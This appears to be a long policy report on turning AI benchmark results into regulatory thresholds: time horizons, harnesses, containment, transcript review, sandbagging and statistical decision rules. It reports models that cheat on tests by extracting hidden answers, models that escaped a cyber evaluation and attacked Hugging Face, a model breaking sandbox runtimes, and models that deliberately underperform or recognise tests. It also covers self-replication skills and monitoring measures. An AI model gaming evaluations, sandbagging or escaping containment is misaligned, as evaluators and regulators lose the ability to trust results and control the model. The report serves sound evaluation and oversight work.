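Here $t$ is the time a human takes to do a task, $P(t)$ is the model's chance of success, and $\beta$ is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The time horizon $h$ is the task length at which the model has a 50% chance of success, since the exponent is zero when $t=h$. The formula uses logarithms because doubling a task's length tends to matter about as much at ten minutes as at ten hours. It has the same form as the formula Ellison and colleagues used for biology questions, with task length in place of difficulty.

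Suppose that the fit gives $h=4$ hours and $\beta=0.7$. The model's chance of success on an eight-hour task is then

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{0.7}}\approx 33\%$$

and on a one-hour task it is $1/(1+e^{-1.4})$, or about 80%. The same model therefore has a 50% time horizon of four hours and an 80% time horizon of one hour. A law would have to specify the success rate as well as the length. The 50% figure suits a threat in which someone can try again after a failure. For a model that has to act alone for a long time without a serious mistake, even 80% may be too low.

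AISI applies the method to hacking. For example, it estimates that Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80% of the time at tasks that take experts 16 minutes, if the tasks resemble those in its collection and the model has 2.5 million tokens for each. AISI timed people on just over a third of the tasks and used expert estimates for the rest. In February 2026, it calculated that the 80% horizon had been doubling every 4.7 months since late 2024, or increasing about sixfold per year. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded that trend.

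Task length is an imperfect measure of difficulty, since models struggle with some things that people do quickly. But it is useful to regulators because a duration has a meaning outside the test. They can connect a finding that a model can do half of all software jobs that take a professional three hours to a risk more easily than they can a score of 67%. METR estimated a horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, with a range from 75 to 350 minutes, and could therefore argue that the model was a low-risk step up from its predecessor, on the same trend as earlier models.

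### Where the time horizon stops working

The argument depends on having tasks that are too long for the model. AISI's hacking collection has only six tasks of eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six every time. If a model succeeds at the longest tasks, the data no longer show the task length at which its success rate falls to 50% or 80%, and the reported horizon becomes an extrapolation. AISI limits tokens to keep the horizon measurable, though it accepts that this understates what the models can do. Without the limit, success rates are too high for it to calculate a horizon at all.

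Models can also cheat on these tests. METR (2026) found in June that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model it had tested with the same harness. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR calculated the model's 50% time horizon in three ways.

| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
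| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the test's reliable range |

A law with a threshold of 40 hours, roughly one working week, would exempt the model under the first treatment and cover it under the other two.

METR normally counts cheating as failure, which is reasonable for measuring how much useful work a model does. However, a model that takes a shortcut might still have been able to do the task properly, so the result may be too low for a dangerous-capability test. Counting cheating as success can make the result too high, because finding a hidden answer doesn't take the skills that the task was meant to require. Discarding the attempts left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that mattered most, and the upper end of the resulting interval was 11,400 hours, or nearly six years of full-time work.

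METR did not regard any of the three figures as a robust measurement. It still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol could not fully automate AI research, based on other benchmark results from OpenAI and the long-term trend in AI capabilities. Those reasons are sensible, but a regulator could not base an automatic rule on them as it could on a repeatable test result. The problem also affects other models and evaluators. The Decoder reports that all five models in an AISI study of hacking tests cheated, in 7.8% to 14.1% of runs.

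A regulator could require evaluators to report all three figures and treat a large gap between them as a sign that the test needs repair. Closing the loopholes and rerunning the affected tasks would be better still, since a successful shortcut is partly a defect in the test environment.

### AI research and self-replication

General autonomy matters to regulators partly because a model that could do AI research by itself might speed up the development of more dangerous models, and a model that could copy itself to other computers might become impossible to shut down.

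METR's RE-Bench addresses the first danger. It gives an AI agent open-ended machine learning engineering problems, such as making a training program run faster, and compares its results with those of human experts given the same amount of time. The comparison has to cover several time limits, because an agent can make quick early gains and then stall while a person keeps improving.

OpenAI's tests of Astra are more recent than RE-Bench, which dates from 2024. One uses 41 real errors from the company's own experiments, which had taken its researchers hours or days to resolve. Astra scored 78.05%, or 32 of the 41. Another test measures the percentage by which a model can cut the time needed to train a small language model. The best human solution saves 72.38%. Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol on both tests, but OpenAI judged it still below the High threshold for AI self-improvement. It noted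 that success with a small training program does not demonstrate the ability to run a frontier-scale one.

OpenAI had to replace some of its earlier research tests. Models were reaching the top scores on one, and another contained problems that nobody could solve under the test conditions. Those problems would have made models look less capable than they were. Outsiders may have trouble spotting such faults in the newer tests, because some depend on OpenAI's private code and hardware.

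RepliBench, which AISI introduced in 2025, tests for autonomous action. It divides self-replication into component skills, such as obtaining money, computing power and a model's files, installing a copy on a new machine and keeping it running. Testing these skills separately is safer than asking a model to escape, and it shows which obstacles remain.

The original RepliBench results come from much weaker models than today's, and more recent evidence is indirect. METR's report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max cited its earlier finding that further incremental development of models like GPT-5 was unlikely to pose a risk through uncontrolled replication. Astra broke four of the five runtimes and one of the three egress proxies in OpenAI's test, so a model trying to leave a machine might get past the first layer of protection. However, OpenAI notes that its real systems have further layers behind that software.

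Component scores are also hard to combine. If self-replication required four skills and a model managed each 80% of the time, it would complete all four only about 41% of the time, assuming the failures were independent. If a model failed completely at one skill, a person could supply the missing part, for instance by paying for a server, and the model would need only the other three. A rule that cleared every model with one low component score would therefore depend on nobody providing such help.

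## Running the test so that the score can be trusted

Evaluators make many choices between receiving a model and publishing a score, and a regulator who sees only the score cannot tell how much those choices affected it. Two official documents give advice on these choices. One is AI 800-2, NIST's draft guidance. The other is *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a July guide from the International Network (NAAIMES), which builds on AI 800-2 and still cites the January draft. The July guide does not cover tests of AI agents, which raise extra problems, but many of its practices apply to them too.

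### Fix the model version

A product name can cover several models, because developers save copies during training, make changes until shortly before release and update the product afterwards. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues point out in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) that a model may change a good deal during a 20-working-day test, so the evaluators' version may differ too much from the released one. A developer could give the regulator a digital fingerprint of the model's files when the test starts and another at release. If the two differ, someone has to repeat at least part of the test.

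The same files can also perform differently on different computers. NAAIMES warns that some providers limit how much text a model can take in, or store its numbers less precisely to save memory. Software bugs can weaken a model in ways the average score hardly shows. The suggested remedy is to compare early results with the developer's published scores and investigate large gaps. For a dangerous-capability test, the comparison should use an ordinary mathematics or programming benchmark, because the developer has an incentive to publish the highest score it can get. If the model falls well short of that score, the set-up is probably faulty.

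### Remove the safeguards, or record them

Developers frequently supplied the US government's testing centre with models whose safeguards were "reduced or removed", according to *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026), which reports that the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026. Reduced safeguards can still spoil a test, as GPT-5.5's refusals did in SecureBio's protein-design tasks, so testers need a version without refusal training and with its filters turned off.

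Testers also need to see the system prompt, which is the set of instructions a developer gives its model. Charnock and colleagues note that a model may fail a question about a dangerous subject because these instructions forbid discussing it. If testers cannot remove a safeguard, they should record that it was in place and count refusals separately from wrong answers.

### Set the harness and the budget

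The effect of a harness is clearest in ARC-AGI-3, a reasoning benchmark from the ARC Prize Foundation. It puts a model into unfamiliar games without instructions and tests whether it can work out the rules and goals and plan its moves. It has nothing to do with weapons or hacking, and a high score doesn't mean that a model is dangerous. On 3 September 2026, the foundation published two results for GPT-6 Astra. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives 62.7% on its Standard harness, which lets the model carry forward notes it has chosen to keep. The model scored 99.9% on a second harness, the Provider Adapter. According to Buntz (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter*, the adapter is specific to OpenAI and preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one call to the next.

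That difference matters a great deal in a long game, because a model that works out a rule on its fifth move and doesn't write it down may have to work it out again on the sixth. The reasoning setting also differed between the two runs, but it can't explain the gap. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 96.7% on the Provider Adapter with its reasoning effort set to none, 34 points more than on the Standard harness at maximum effort.

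The better result also cost less, at 18,817 dollars against about 26,000, so a bigger budget is a poor substitute for a suitable harness. On the tasks that Astra solved with both, the adapter runs used 49% fewer tokens, so the same number of tokens would have covered almost twice as many of these tasks.

Evaluators still have to set a budget. DCOD's *Agents IA : le NIST impose ses premiers standards de sécurité* (2026) cites an example from the draft of AI 800-2 that limits an agent to 500,000 weighted tokens for everything it reads and writes. Evaluators can check whether such a limit is too tight by doubling it for a few tasks. If the score rises sharply, the original score reflected the budget more than the model's ability.

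### One harness or the best score

Astra would have scored below a legal threshold of 80% on one harness and above it on the other. Regulators could avoid this ambiguity by requiring the same harness for every model. Anyone could then repeat the test, and companies would know in advance how it worked. Comparisons between models would also be fair in at least one sense. After Astra's release, many outlets compared its 99.9% with the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although the lower figure came from the Standard harness. TNW admits that it did the same in its launch coverage.

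But a fixed harness can suit one company's models and handicap another's. In July 2026, OpenAI investigated GPT-5.6 Sol's low score on ARC-AGI-3. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes the improvement to retaining the model's reasoning between steps and to compaction, which summarises old material instead of cutting it off. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* gives the new score as 38.3%. That is nearly five times the earlier 7.8%, but OpenAI claims only a tripling, so the two scores probably come from different sets of tasks.

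OpenAI had a commercial reason to find those settings. If ARC-AGI-3 had been a weapons test, and a low score had spared the company some legal duties, OpenAI would have had a reason not to change the harness. Regulators therefore can't expect developers to volunteer the set-up that produces the highest score on a danger test.

François Chollet, co-founder of ARC Prize, has proposed excluding any harness that is built for the benchmark or contains knowledge of its format, while accepting general settings that every customer can use. Companies may then use different settings as long as they clearly report the settings and the cost. A danger test needs a slightly different rule. It should also exclude hints about the test format, because they raise the score without making the model more dangerous. But a hacking test should include a harness built for hacking in general, even if no customer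 can buy it, because attackers can build one too.

A law can require testers to report the best score they find with a stated amount of effort, such as four weeks' work by two engineers. Requiring the "best achievable" score would be too strict, because someone may always find a better harness later, so no tester could ever certify that the search was complete.

The most practical solution is to run both tests. Testers would run the benchmark on every model with one fixed harness, so that scores could be compared over time. They would then try to improve on that score, starting with any set-up that the developer uses in its products or its advertised results. The higher score would determine whether the model had crossed the threshold. OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, advertises the 99.9% score, so under this rule the company could not offer testers only the set-up that produced 62.7%.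 Using the higher score will produce some extra false alarms, which is acceptable for screening.

### Tune on some questions and score on others

Testers who keep adjusting a prompt until the score goes up may end up with one that suits those particular questions and no others. NAAIMES calls this one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. It recommends dividing a benchmark into three separate parts:

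- two to five questions for trying things out by hand;
- 70–80% of the questions for tuning the prompts and settings;
- the remaining 20–30% for the reported score, which nobody looks at until the tuning is finished.

The split makes the score less precise. If DualChem's testers followed it, only 120 to 180 of the 600 questions would count towards the score, and the standard error of the best model's 67% would rise from 1.9 percentage points to between 3.5 and 4.3. NAAIMES treats the percentages as a rule of thumb, because the number of questions in each part is what matters. A regulator could avoid most of the loss of precision by publishing a separate set of practice questions for tuning and using the whole secret set for the score.

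### Run enough attempts

A model can answer the same question differently each time. Testers usually reduce this variation by lowering the temperature, a setting that controls how much chance affects the model's choice of words. But NAAIMES notes that answers vary even at zero temperature, for example because of how the provider's computers group requests. Testers therefore need to run each task several times. A small trial run will show whether the software works before they spend the full budget.

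An average over these attempts can hide how consistently a model solves each task. Suppose one model solves 50 of 100 tasks every time and fails the other 50 every time, while a second model has an even chance on every task. Both average 50%. With ten attempts per task, the first model still solves only 50 tasks, but the second will almost certainly solve nearly all of them, since its chance of failing any one task ten times in a row is about 0.1%. An attacker who can keep trying would prefer the second model. Reporting results task by task would let readers see this difference. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) points NIST to research on how reliable AI agents are.

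### Keep the model inside the test

Evaluators have to contain a hacking test so that it harms nobody, and poor containment can also ruin the score. In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped a cyber evaluation and compromised Hugging Face. METR's investigation found that about 700 of some 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had joined the attack. The attack seemed mainly intended to find out how the scoring program worked. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program* reports that the incident renewed scrutiny of evaluation practices and strengthened calls for test environments that are realistic but harder for models to manipulate.

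On 16 October, three American agencies (NIST, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency) published advice on containment, consisting of ten voluntary practices for incidents during training and evaluation. The practices concern agents that breach their operator's limits by taking significant actions nobody instructed them to take. Executive Gov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* says the practices draw partly on the US testing centre's experience of running secure tests.

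The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* describes the practices in detail ("SI" means super intelligence, the US government's new official term for AI). Before a test, operators should give the agent only the access it needs, use machines they can discard afterwards, and allow only network connections on an approved list. Operators should also have people and AI systems try to break these controls. During the test, monitors should watch for actions outside the agreed scope, and a policy for shutting the agent down should already be in place.

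After an incident, operators should preserve the evidence and check that the monitors, network limits and shutdown controls work before restarting. A test should begin or resume only if senior leadership is satisfied with the level of risk. The agencies also want companies to report near-misses to the government, beyond what the law already requires. A regulator that orders danger tests could make these practices a condition of running them. The practices are aimed especially at unreleased models with reduced safeguards, the kind capability testers ask for.

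Containment can make a test less realistic, since a real attacker would have the internet. But Smith (2026), in *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices*, reports that NIST's draft treats internet access as a particularly consequential choice because models can search for the answers. Cutting the connection contains the model and prevents these searches, but the model may then fail a task because it can't read a software manual. Testers can put copies of manuals and common tools inside the test network. They should also report that the model worked offline, so that nobody takes its failures as evidence of what it could do with a connection.

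### Read the transcripts, then score

A transcript records everything the model received, wrote and did during an attempt. Near-zero scores are a good reason to read some transcripts, because the score alone doesn't show what went wrong. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reviews 160 replays and reasoning records from two models that had scored 0.43% and 0.18%. If a test for dangerous capabilities produced scores that low and nobody read the transcripts, the scores might be mistaken for proof that the models were safe.

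Testers should sort the failures by cause. Suppose a model succeeds in 30 of 100 attempts, and the transcripts show that a faulty tool caused 20 of the 70 failures. The success rate is 30% across all attempts but 37.5% across the 80 valid ones. Even the second figure may be wrong, because the tool may have broken down mostly on long and difficult tasks. Testers should repair the tool and run the 20 attempts again.

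Successes need checking too, since a model may have found an answer file or disabled a test it was supposed to pass. For large numbers of transcripts, NAAIMES suggests using a second model to search for cheating and refusals, and comparing its findings with those of human readers on a representative sample. It recommends the same comparison with humans when a model marks the answers. Evaluators should keep the marking model's records as well as the transcripts, so that an outsider can tell whether a surprising score came from the tested model or the marking model.

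Testers should write down the scoring rule and planned analysis before they see any results. Otherwise they could choose, perhaps without noticing, the rule that gives the answer they expected. METR's three figures for GPT-5.6 Sol show how far apart the answers can be.

### Look for deliberate underperformance

All these precautions depend on the model not sandbagging, which means deliberately underperforming. A model may sandbag on its own or because a developer has trained or prompted it to do badly. This is a serious problem for a rule-out test, which relies on the model's failures to show that it is safe.

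The earlier formula for what a failed test proves can include this risk. If a capable model sandbags successfully with probability $s$, the testers' chance of finding the capability falls from $e$ to $e(1-s)$. With $e$ at 90% and $s$ at 20%, that chance is 72%, and a failed test reduces a 50% suspicion that the model is capable to about 22% instead of 9%. Repeating the test doesn't help much, because a model that sandbags consistently will fail every time.

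A danger score far below what the model's general ability would predict may mean that the test understates what the model can do. The low score alone proves little, since a developer may have removed dangerous material from the training data for good reasons. Testers can read the model's written reasoning, which Charnock and colleagues say helps to distinguish real limits from refusals and apparent underperformance. They can also train the model briefly on similar tasks. If its score rises much more than that of a comparable model given the same training, the model probably had the ability already.

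A model may behave differently when something in the input suggests that it is being tested. This evaluation awareness makes sandbagging easier. It is most damaging to propensity tests, which are meant to show how a model behaves in normal use. Charnock and colleagues mention that Apollo, an outside evaluator, raised this concern about the low rates of deception it found in Claude Sonnet 4.5. In a capability test, awareness does no harm if the model still performs as well as it can.

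Testers usually measure evaluation awareness by counting the transcripts in which the model says it may be in a test. NAAIMES wants testers to publish such findings with the score and discuss how they affect it. Suppose a model succeeds in 90 of 200 attempts, or 45%, and mentions a possible test in 20 of the failed attempts. If it failed all 20 on purpose, its true success rate would be 55%. A regulator with a threshold of 50% could not be sure from this result that the model is below it.

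Any rate measured this way is a minimum, because a model can recognise a test without mentioning it. NAAIMES describes measuring this silent awareness as an open line of research. Testers can make tasks look more like ordinary work and see whether the score changes, but the model may recognise the new version too. If a model hides an ability consistently and leaves no trace in its reasoning, its transcripts may look the same as those of a model that lacks the ability, so transcripts alone cannot rule out a hidden ability.

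### Give outside testers enough access

Looking inside the model may help evaluators uncover harmful behaviour and possible sandbagging. Charnock and colleagues report that full access to the internal workings has been the most useful kind of access for this on openly available models, but as of January 2026 no outside evaluator had tried it on a company's closed model. Their paper proposes three levels of access, each including the one before.

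| Level | Access to the model | Information from the developer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ask questions, read its reasoning, use versions without refusal training, turn filters off | System prompt, list of safeguards, topics in the training data, summary of the company's own test results |
| 2 | Train it on the tester's own data, see the probability it gives to each possible next word | How the company ran its own tests, and the settings of the released product |
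| 3 | Read and change its internal activity, control how further training works | Full internal test reports and transcripts, detailed contents of the training data |

The second level helps with rare failures. If a model gives a particular short, dangerous answer once in 1,000 attempts, a tester who samples 100 answers has about a 90% chance of never seeing it. A tester who can read the probabilities can calculate its frequency directly. This advantage is smaller for models that reason at length before they answer, because the probability of the answer depends on the reasoning that precedes it. Further training is useful at any answer length, and Charnock and colleagues say it gives a more reliable upper estimate of what a model can do.

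Time is often the scarcest resource. The EU's code of practice treats at least 20 working days as appropriate for most evaluations. Charnock and colleagues also allow 20 working days at the lowest level of their proposed standard, which they regard as the minimum under the code. Outside testers had only a week with Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, so both tests fell short of that level. Running attempts in parallel saves time, but people still have to find out why an attempt failed, adjust the harness and try again.

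Companies worry that wider access will expose trade secrets or let someone misuse a model without safeguards. Charnock and colleagues think that controlled connections to the developer's own servers, temporary accounts and confidentiality agreements would address most of these concerns at the second level of access, which they consider clearly within reach today. A regulator could reasonably require the second level wherever a developer relies on a model's failure in a test to avoid a legal duty. A model that passes a dangerous task at the first level has already shown the ability, so deeper access would add little to that finding.

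### Report the conditions with the score

Even a carefully run test is of little use to a regulator if the report leaves out how the testers ran it. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) propose a six-part reporting standard for chemical and biological benchmarks. They developed the standard with 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies, and expect it to be fairly easy to extend to other fields, such as cybersecurity.

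| Part | What the report must state |
|---|---|
| Threat | The scenario, any results that would show or exclude the capability, and a sample question with a response |
| Test and scoring | The number and type of questions, the origin of the marking criteria, and how well markers agreed |
| Elicitation | The exact model version, the active safeguards and the methods used to get the best performance |
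| Model's results | Typical or maximum scores, their uncertainty, the number of runs and results under other conditions |
| Baseline | Who the human test-takers were, how they performed and how their test differed, or why there were none |
| Interpretation | The conclusion, what would disprove it, predictions for the near future, the time allowed before release and notable disagreements |

For its report on the o3 model, OpenAI used ProtocolQA, a test about laboratory protocols, but replaced the multiple-choice format with open questions to make it harder. McCaslin and colleagues accept that such a change can improve a test. But readers who didn't know about it would compare the score with results from a much easier version.

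The last part of the standard is the most useful for a rule-out test, because a developer who has to state in advance what result would disprove its claim of safety can't easily explain away a bad score later. NIST's draft is less specific about danger, but it also calls for measures of uncertainty and for claims that go no further than the benchmark supports, according to Smith.

Compliance with STREAM shows only that a report is clear. A developer could use a poor harness, allow just two attempts per task and have no human baseline, and still meet the standard if it disclosed and explained each choice. The regulator therefore needs separate minimum requirements for the test itself.

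Some details are too dangerous to publish, such as a question that reveals how to overcome a step in making a weapon. McCaslin and colleagues recommend that developers leave these out of the public report and show them to an independent body, such as a government AI institute. That body then adds a statement to the report. A regulator could require developers to give it the full report and the transcripts, and let them omit from the public version only what the independent body agrees is hazardous.

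## Setting a threshold and deciding whether a model has crossed it

A regulator with a full test report still has to decide whether the result has regulatory consequences. To do so, it needs a threshold to compare the score with and a rule for scores too uncertain to place clearly above or below it.

### Where to put the threshold

One option is to set the threshold at a human expert's score. Legislators can easily understand a comparison with a virologist, but in the trial by Hong and colleagues, models with strong scores on the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) gave novices little measurable help in the laboratory. An expert-level threshold could also be too high, since a novice may gain a lot from a model that knows less than an expert.

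The expert score is also an estimate. Suppose experts average 50%, with a standard error of 4 percentage points because only a few took the test, and a model scores 44%, with a standard error of 3.5 points. The 6-point gap has a standard error of $\sqrt{3.5^2+4^2}$, or about 5.3 points. This is nearly as large as the gap, so the model may be as good as the experts. A law can avoid this problem by fixing the threshold at 50%, but that figure would only roughly approximate expert performance.

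The threshold can also be the score of an older model that experts have judged safe, as in the EU proposal by Hobbhahn and colleagues. Evaluators should then run the older model and the new one several times on the same questions instead of relying on published scores. *evalci* (2026), a paper on software for comparing test results, warns that scores from two runs of one model can differ by more than the reported gap between two models.

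Regulators can also ask experts what score a model would get if it had the dangerous ability. This is the best basis in principle because it ties the threshold to the harm, but it is also the hardest to justify because it requires evidence of how real-world success rises with the score. For biology, that would mean several laboratory trials with models of different strengths.

Whichever method they use, regulators can set the final threshold lower as a safety margin.

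### METR's template

METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI* is a draft policy for developers whose models are well behind the frontier. The developer lists some benchmarks that are cheap to run and sets a threshold for each. METR leaves the thresholds blank but supplies reference scores. On ProtocolQA, the LAB-Bench test about faulty protocols, human experts scored 79%, OpenAI's o1-preview 73.1% and GPT-4o 57.4%. On BioLP-bench, a similar test, the average expert scored 38.4%, o1 33% and GPT-4o 20%. METR wants thresholds for dangerous capabilities to be "significantly below" the scores of both the experts and the reference models.

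More thorough testing for dangerous capabilities is unnecessary only if the model scores below every threshold, including those for general knowledge, mathematics and programming, and the developer has not specially trained it on chemical or biological data. Otherwise, the developer has to run those tests and add whatever protections the results call for.

Requiring a model to stay below every threshold is cautious, but each extra benchmark adds false alarms. If a harmless model had an 80% chance of staying below each of six thresholds, and the results were independent, it would stay below all six only 26% of the time. Scores on real benchmarks tend to be correlated, so the actual figure would be higher. A regulator who adds tests should still check how many harmless models the whole set would flag.

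### Numbers that companies have published

In February 2025, xAI, the developer of the Grok models, published a draft safety framework with numerical thresholds (xAI, 2025). The company presented the figures as examples and planned to choose the final ones later.

| Test | Example threshold | Reference score in the draft |
|---|---|---|
| VCT | 15% | Experts 22.1%, best model 35.4% |
| WMDP, biology | 65% | GPT-4 82.2% |
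| ProtocolQA | 50% | Experts 79% |
| BioLP-bench | 20% | Average expert 38.4% |
| Cybench | 30% | Leading model 35% |
| WMDP, cybersecurity | 50% | GPT-4 55.3% |

Existing models had already scored above all six thresholds, counting METR's figures for ProtocolQA and BioLP-bench. The draft used the thresholds to judge whether Grok's safeguards were adequate, so xAI could have met them just by training Grok to refuse the questions. If they had been limits on capability instead, they would have been strict, since a new Grok that only matched GPT-4 would have crossed two of them. A regulator who borrowed these figures would have to specify whether models should be tested with safeguards on or off.

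*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) reports that xAI removed the draft's thresholds from the final version in August 2025. Grok 4, released a month earlier, had exceeded the draft's thresholds for hacking.

The December 2025 version of xAI (2025) had two numerical thresholds, both for behaviour rather than capability. A model had to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry. It also had to be dishonest less than half the time on MASK, a test that compares a model's answers to neutral questions with its answers under pressure to lie.

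The LessWrong forum post *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* called these thresholds nearly meaningless because meeting them is little evidence of safety. It also criticised xAI for dismissing concerns about the MASK results of a coding model, Grok Code Fast 1, on the grounds that few people would use it as a general assistant, even though the rule contained no exception for coding models.

xAI's (2026) framework, which took effect on 30 June 2026, has no numerical thresholds. The company promises to apply "appropriate safety margins" and to make an overall judgement on all the evidence. Magic, the other company METR singled out for relying on benchmarks, describes its dangerous capability levels in words and calls them illustrative. According to METR, Microsoft prefers qualitative thresholds because it wants flexibility while the science is still developing.

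Stelling and colleagues rated twelve company frameworks from 0% to 100% on how fully they met each of 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Eight scored 10% or less for quantitative capability thresholds, often because they used phrases such as "meaningful uplift" without defining "meaningful". OpenAI was a partial exception, since one of its thresholds for AI self-improvement is a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months.

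No company scored more than 10% for quantitative thresholds on safeguards against misuse. That seems harsh on xAI, whose limit of 1 in 20 restricted questions is such a threshold, and Stelling and colleagues accept that their ratings involve judgement. More basically, no company stated both the probability and the severity of the harm it would accept. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but does not say how likely such harm must be to become unacceptable. Without that probability, outsiders cannot tell whether a threshold is too high.

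Companies have updated their frameworks since then, but the *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (Future of Life Institute, 2026) found that these frameworks still sometimes lack quantitative thresholds. Regulators who want a quantitative threshold will therefore have to develop most of it themselves.

### When the score is close to the threshold

Suppose that the threshold is 50% and a model answers 88 of 200 questions correctly, or 44%. If the questions are independent, the standard error is

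$$\sqrt{\frac{0.44\times0.56}{200}}\approx 3.5 \text{ percentage points}$$

To rule out with 95% confidence that the model has crossed the threshold, the regulator adds 1.645 standard errors to its score. This gives an upper bound of 49.8%, just below the threshold, so the model passes.

Whether the model passes depends on the formula. The calculation assumes that errors follow a normal distribution, and *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) argues against this assumption for tests with fewer than a few hundred questions. An exact calculation from the binomial distribution puts the upper bound at about 50.1%, and the model fails. Both figures are correctly calculated, so the rule has to specify which formula to use.

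Related questions cause a bigger problem. Five questions about the same laboratory protocol provide less evidence than five about different protocols, because a model that misunderstands the protocol may get them all wrong. If the questions come in groups of $m$ and results within a group have a correlation of $\rho$, the variance grows by a factor of

$$1+(m-1)\rho$$

If the questions come in groups of five, with a correlation of 0.25 within each group, the variance doubles, so the 200 questions provide only as much information as 100 independent ones. The standard error rises to 5.0 points and the upper bound to 52.2%, so the regulator can no longer conclude that the model is below the threshold.

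Evaluators can estimate this effect from the results. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends clustered standard errors, a method from the social sciences. *EU-Agent-Bench* (2025), which tests whether AI agents break EU law, uses the method for 600 requests that its designers derived from 60 originals. If $s_i$ is the score on request $i$, $\bar{s}$ is the average and $n$ is the number of requests, the adjusted standard error is

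$$SE_{\text{clustered}}=\sqrt{SE^2+\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{c}\sum_{\substack{i,j\in c\\ i\neq j}}(s_i-\bar{s})(s_j-\bar{s})}$$

where each group $c$ contains the requests derived from one original. When two requests in a group both score above the average, or both below it, their product is positive and the standard error grows. If all ten versions of each request always got the same score, the 600 requests would be worth only 60, and the standard error would be about 3.2 times the ordinary one. Such large corrections do occur, as *evalci* cites work in which clustered standard errors were more than three times the usual figure.

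### Rare successes

For some dangers, a single success matters more than the average. Suppose that a model attacks a simulated network ten times and fails every time. The highest success rate still compatible with this result, at 95% confidence, is

$$1-0.05^{1/10}\approx 26\%$$

A model that succeeds a quarter of the time could fail ten attempts in a row through bad luck. Even a 5% success rate is useful to an attacker who can keep trying, because 50 independent attempts would give a 92% chance of at least one success.

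To rule out a 5% success rate with 95% confidence, evaluators need 59 failures in a row, and to rule out a 1% rate they need 299. Runs on AISI's simulated network cost roughly 85 dollars each with Claude Opus 4.6, so 59 attempts would cost about 5,000 dollars and 299 about 25,000. Both totals are well above the 1,000-dollar ceiling that Hobbhahn and colleagues suggest, but small for a company releasing a frontier model. A law that requires ten attempts can't sensibly treat ten failures as proof that a model is unable to carry out the attack.

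These figures apply only to the network in the test. A model might fail there every time because of one obstacle, and succeed every time on a network without it. Evaluators should therefore spread the attempts over several networks, and use the clustered method because attempts on the same network are related.

### Fixing the rule and deciding who bears the uncertainty

With 200 independent questions and a threshold of 50%, a score between about 44% and 56% is too close to the threshold for the developer to show that the model is below it or for the regulator to show that the model is above it. The law has to specify what happens to models in this range.

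If the regulator has to prove that a model has crossed the threshold, the developer benefits from a poor test. A score of 55% on 200 questions would not be enough to prove it, but the same score on 2,000 questions would. If the developer has to prove that the model is below the threshold, a developer who is confident in the model has a reason to pay for a longer test. A model whose true score is 44% has only about an even chance of passing on 200 questions, but about an 80% chance on 420.

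If it is unclear whether a model needs protections, the developer should generally have to apply them, because it controls the model, knows it best and can most easily pay for more evidence. Under the template, a developer who cannot rule out a dangerous capability has to add the required protections or stop development and deployment until they are in place.

Some developers of harmless models will face extra duties as a result. When the threshold is used for screening, this means only a closer review. Before imposing a fine, however, the authority should have to prove that the developer broke the rule.

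Like the scoring rule, the decision rule has to be written down before the test. It should specify the threshold, the formula, the confidence level, the number of attempts and how to treat refusals and faulty runs. xAI's response to the MASK results shows that once a test is over, a company can easily find an exception that the rule did not provide for.

Retests also need a limit. A model whose true score is exactly 50% has about a 5% chance of passing any one test. With five attempts on fresh questions, its chance of passing at least once is about 23%. The regulator can prevent this by combining the results of all the tests, so that a retest adds evidence instead of replacing the earlier failure.

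### Leaving room for improvement between tests

A score can become outdated because developers may train the model further after the test and users may find better prompts and tools. The template therefore calls for new tests at least every six months, and whenever a developer trains a model with four times as much effective compute as the last one it tested. Effective compute counts better algorithms as well as the amount of computation used in training.

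The margin has to cover the improvement possible before the next test. Suppose scores on a benchmark have been rising by 9 points every six months and the dangerous level is 50%. Subtracting 9 points for progress and 5.8 for statistical error leaves about 35%. A developer whose model reaches 35% should start preparing protections, because the model could reach the dangerous level by the next test.

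For measures that grow exponentially, the margin should be a ratio. At the rate AISI calculated for hacking, with the 80% time horizon doubling every 4.7 months, six months would increase it by a factor of

$$2^{6/4.7}\approx 2.4$$

If the dangerous level were a horizon of 60 minutes, preparations would have to begin at about 25 minutes, or at about 10 minutes if tests were run once a year. xAI's 2026 framework requires a full risk assessment only once a year, although events such as a model update may lead to smaller tests in between. AISI later found models that had exceeded the trend, so even these margins may be too small.

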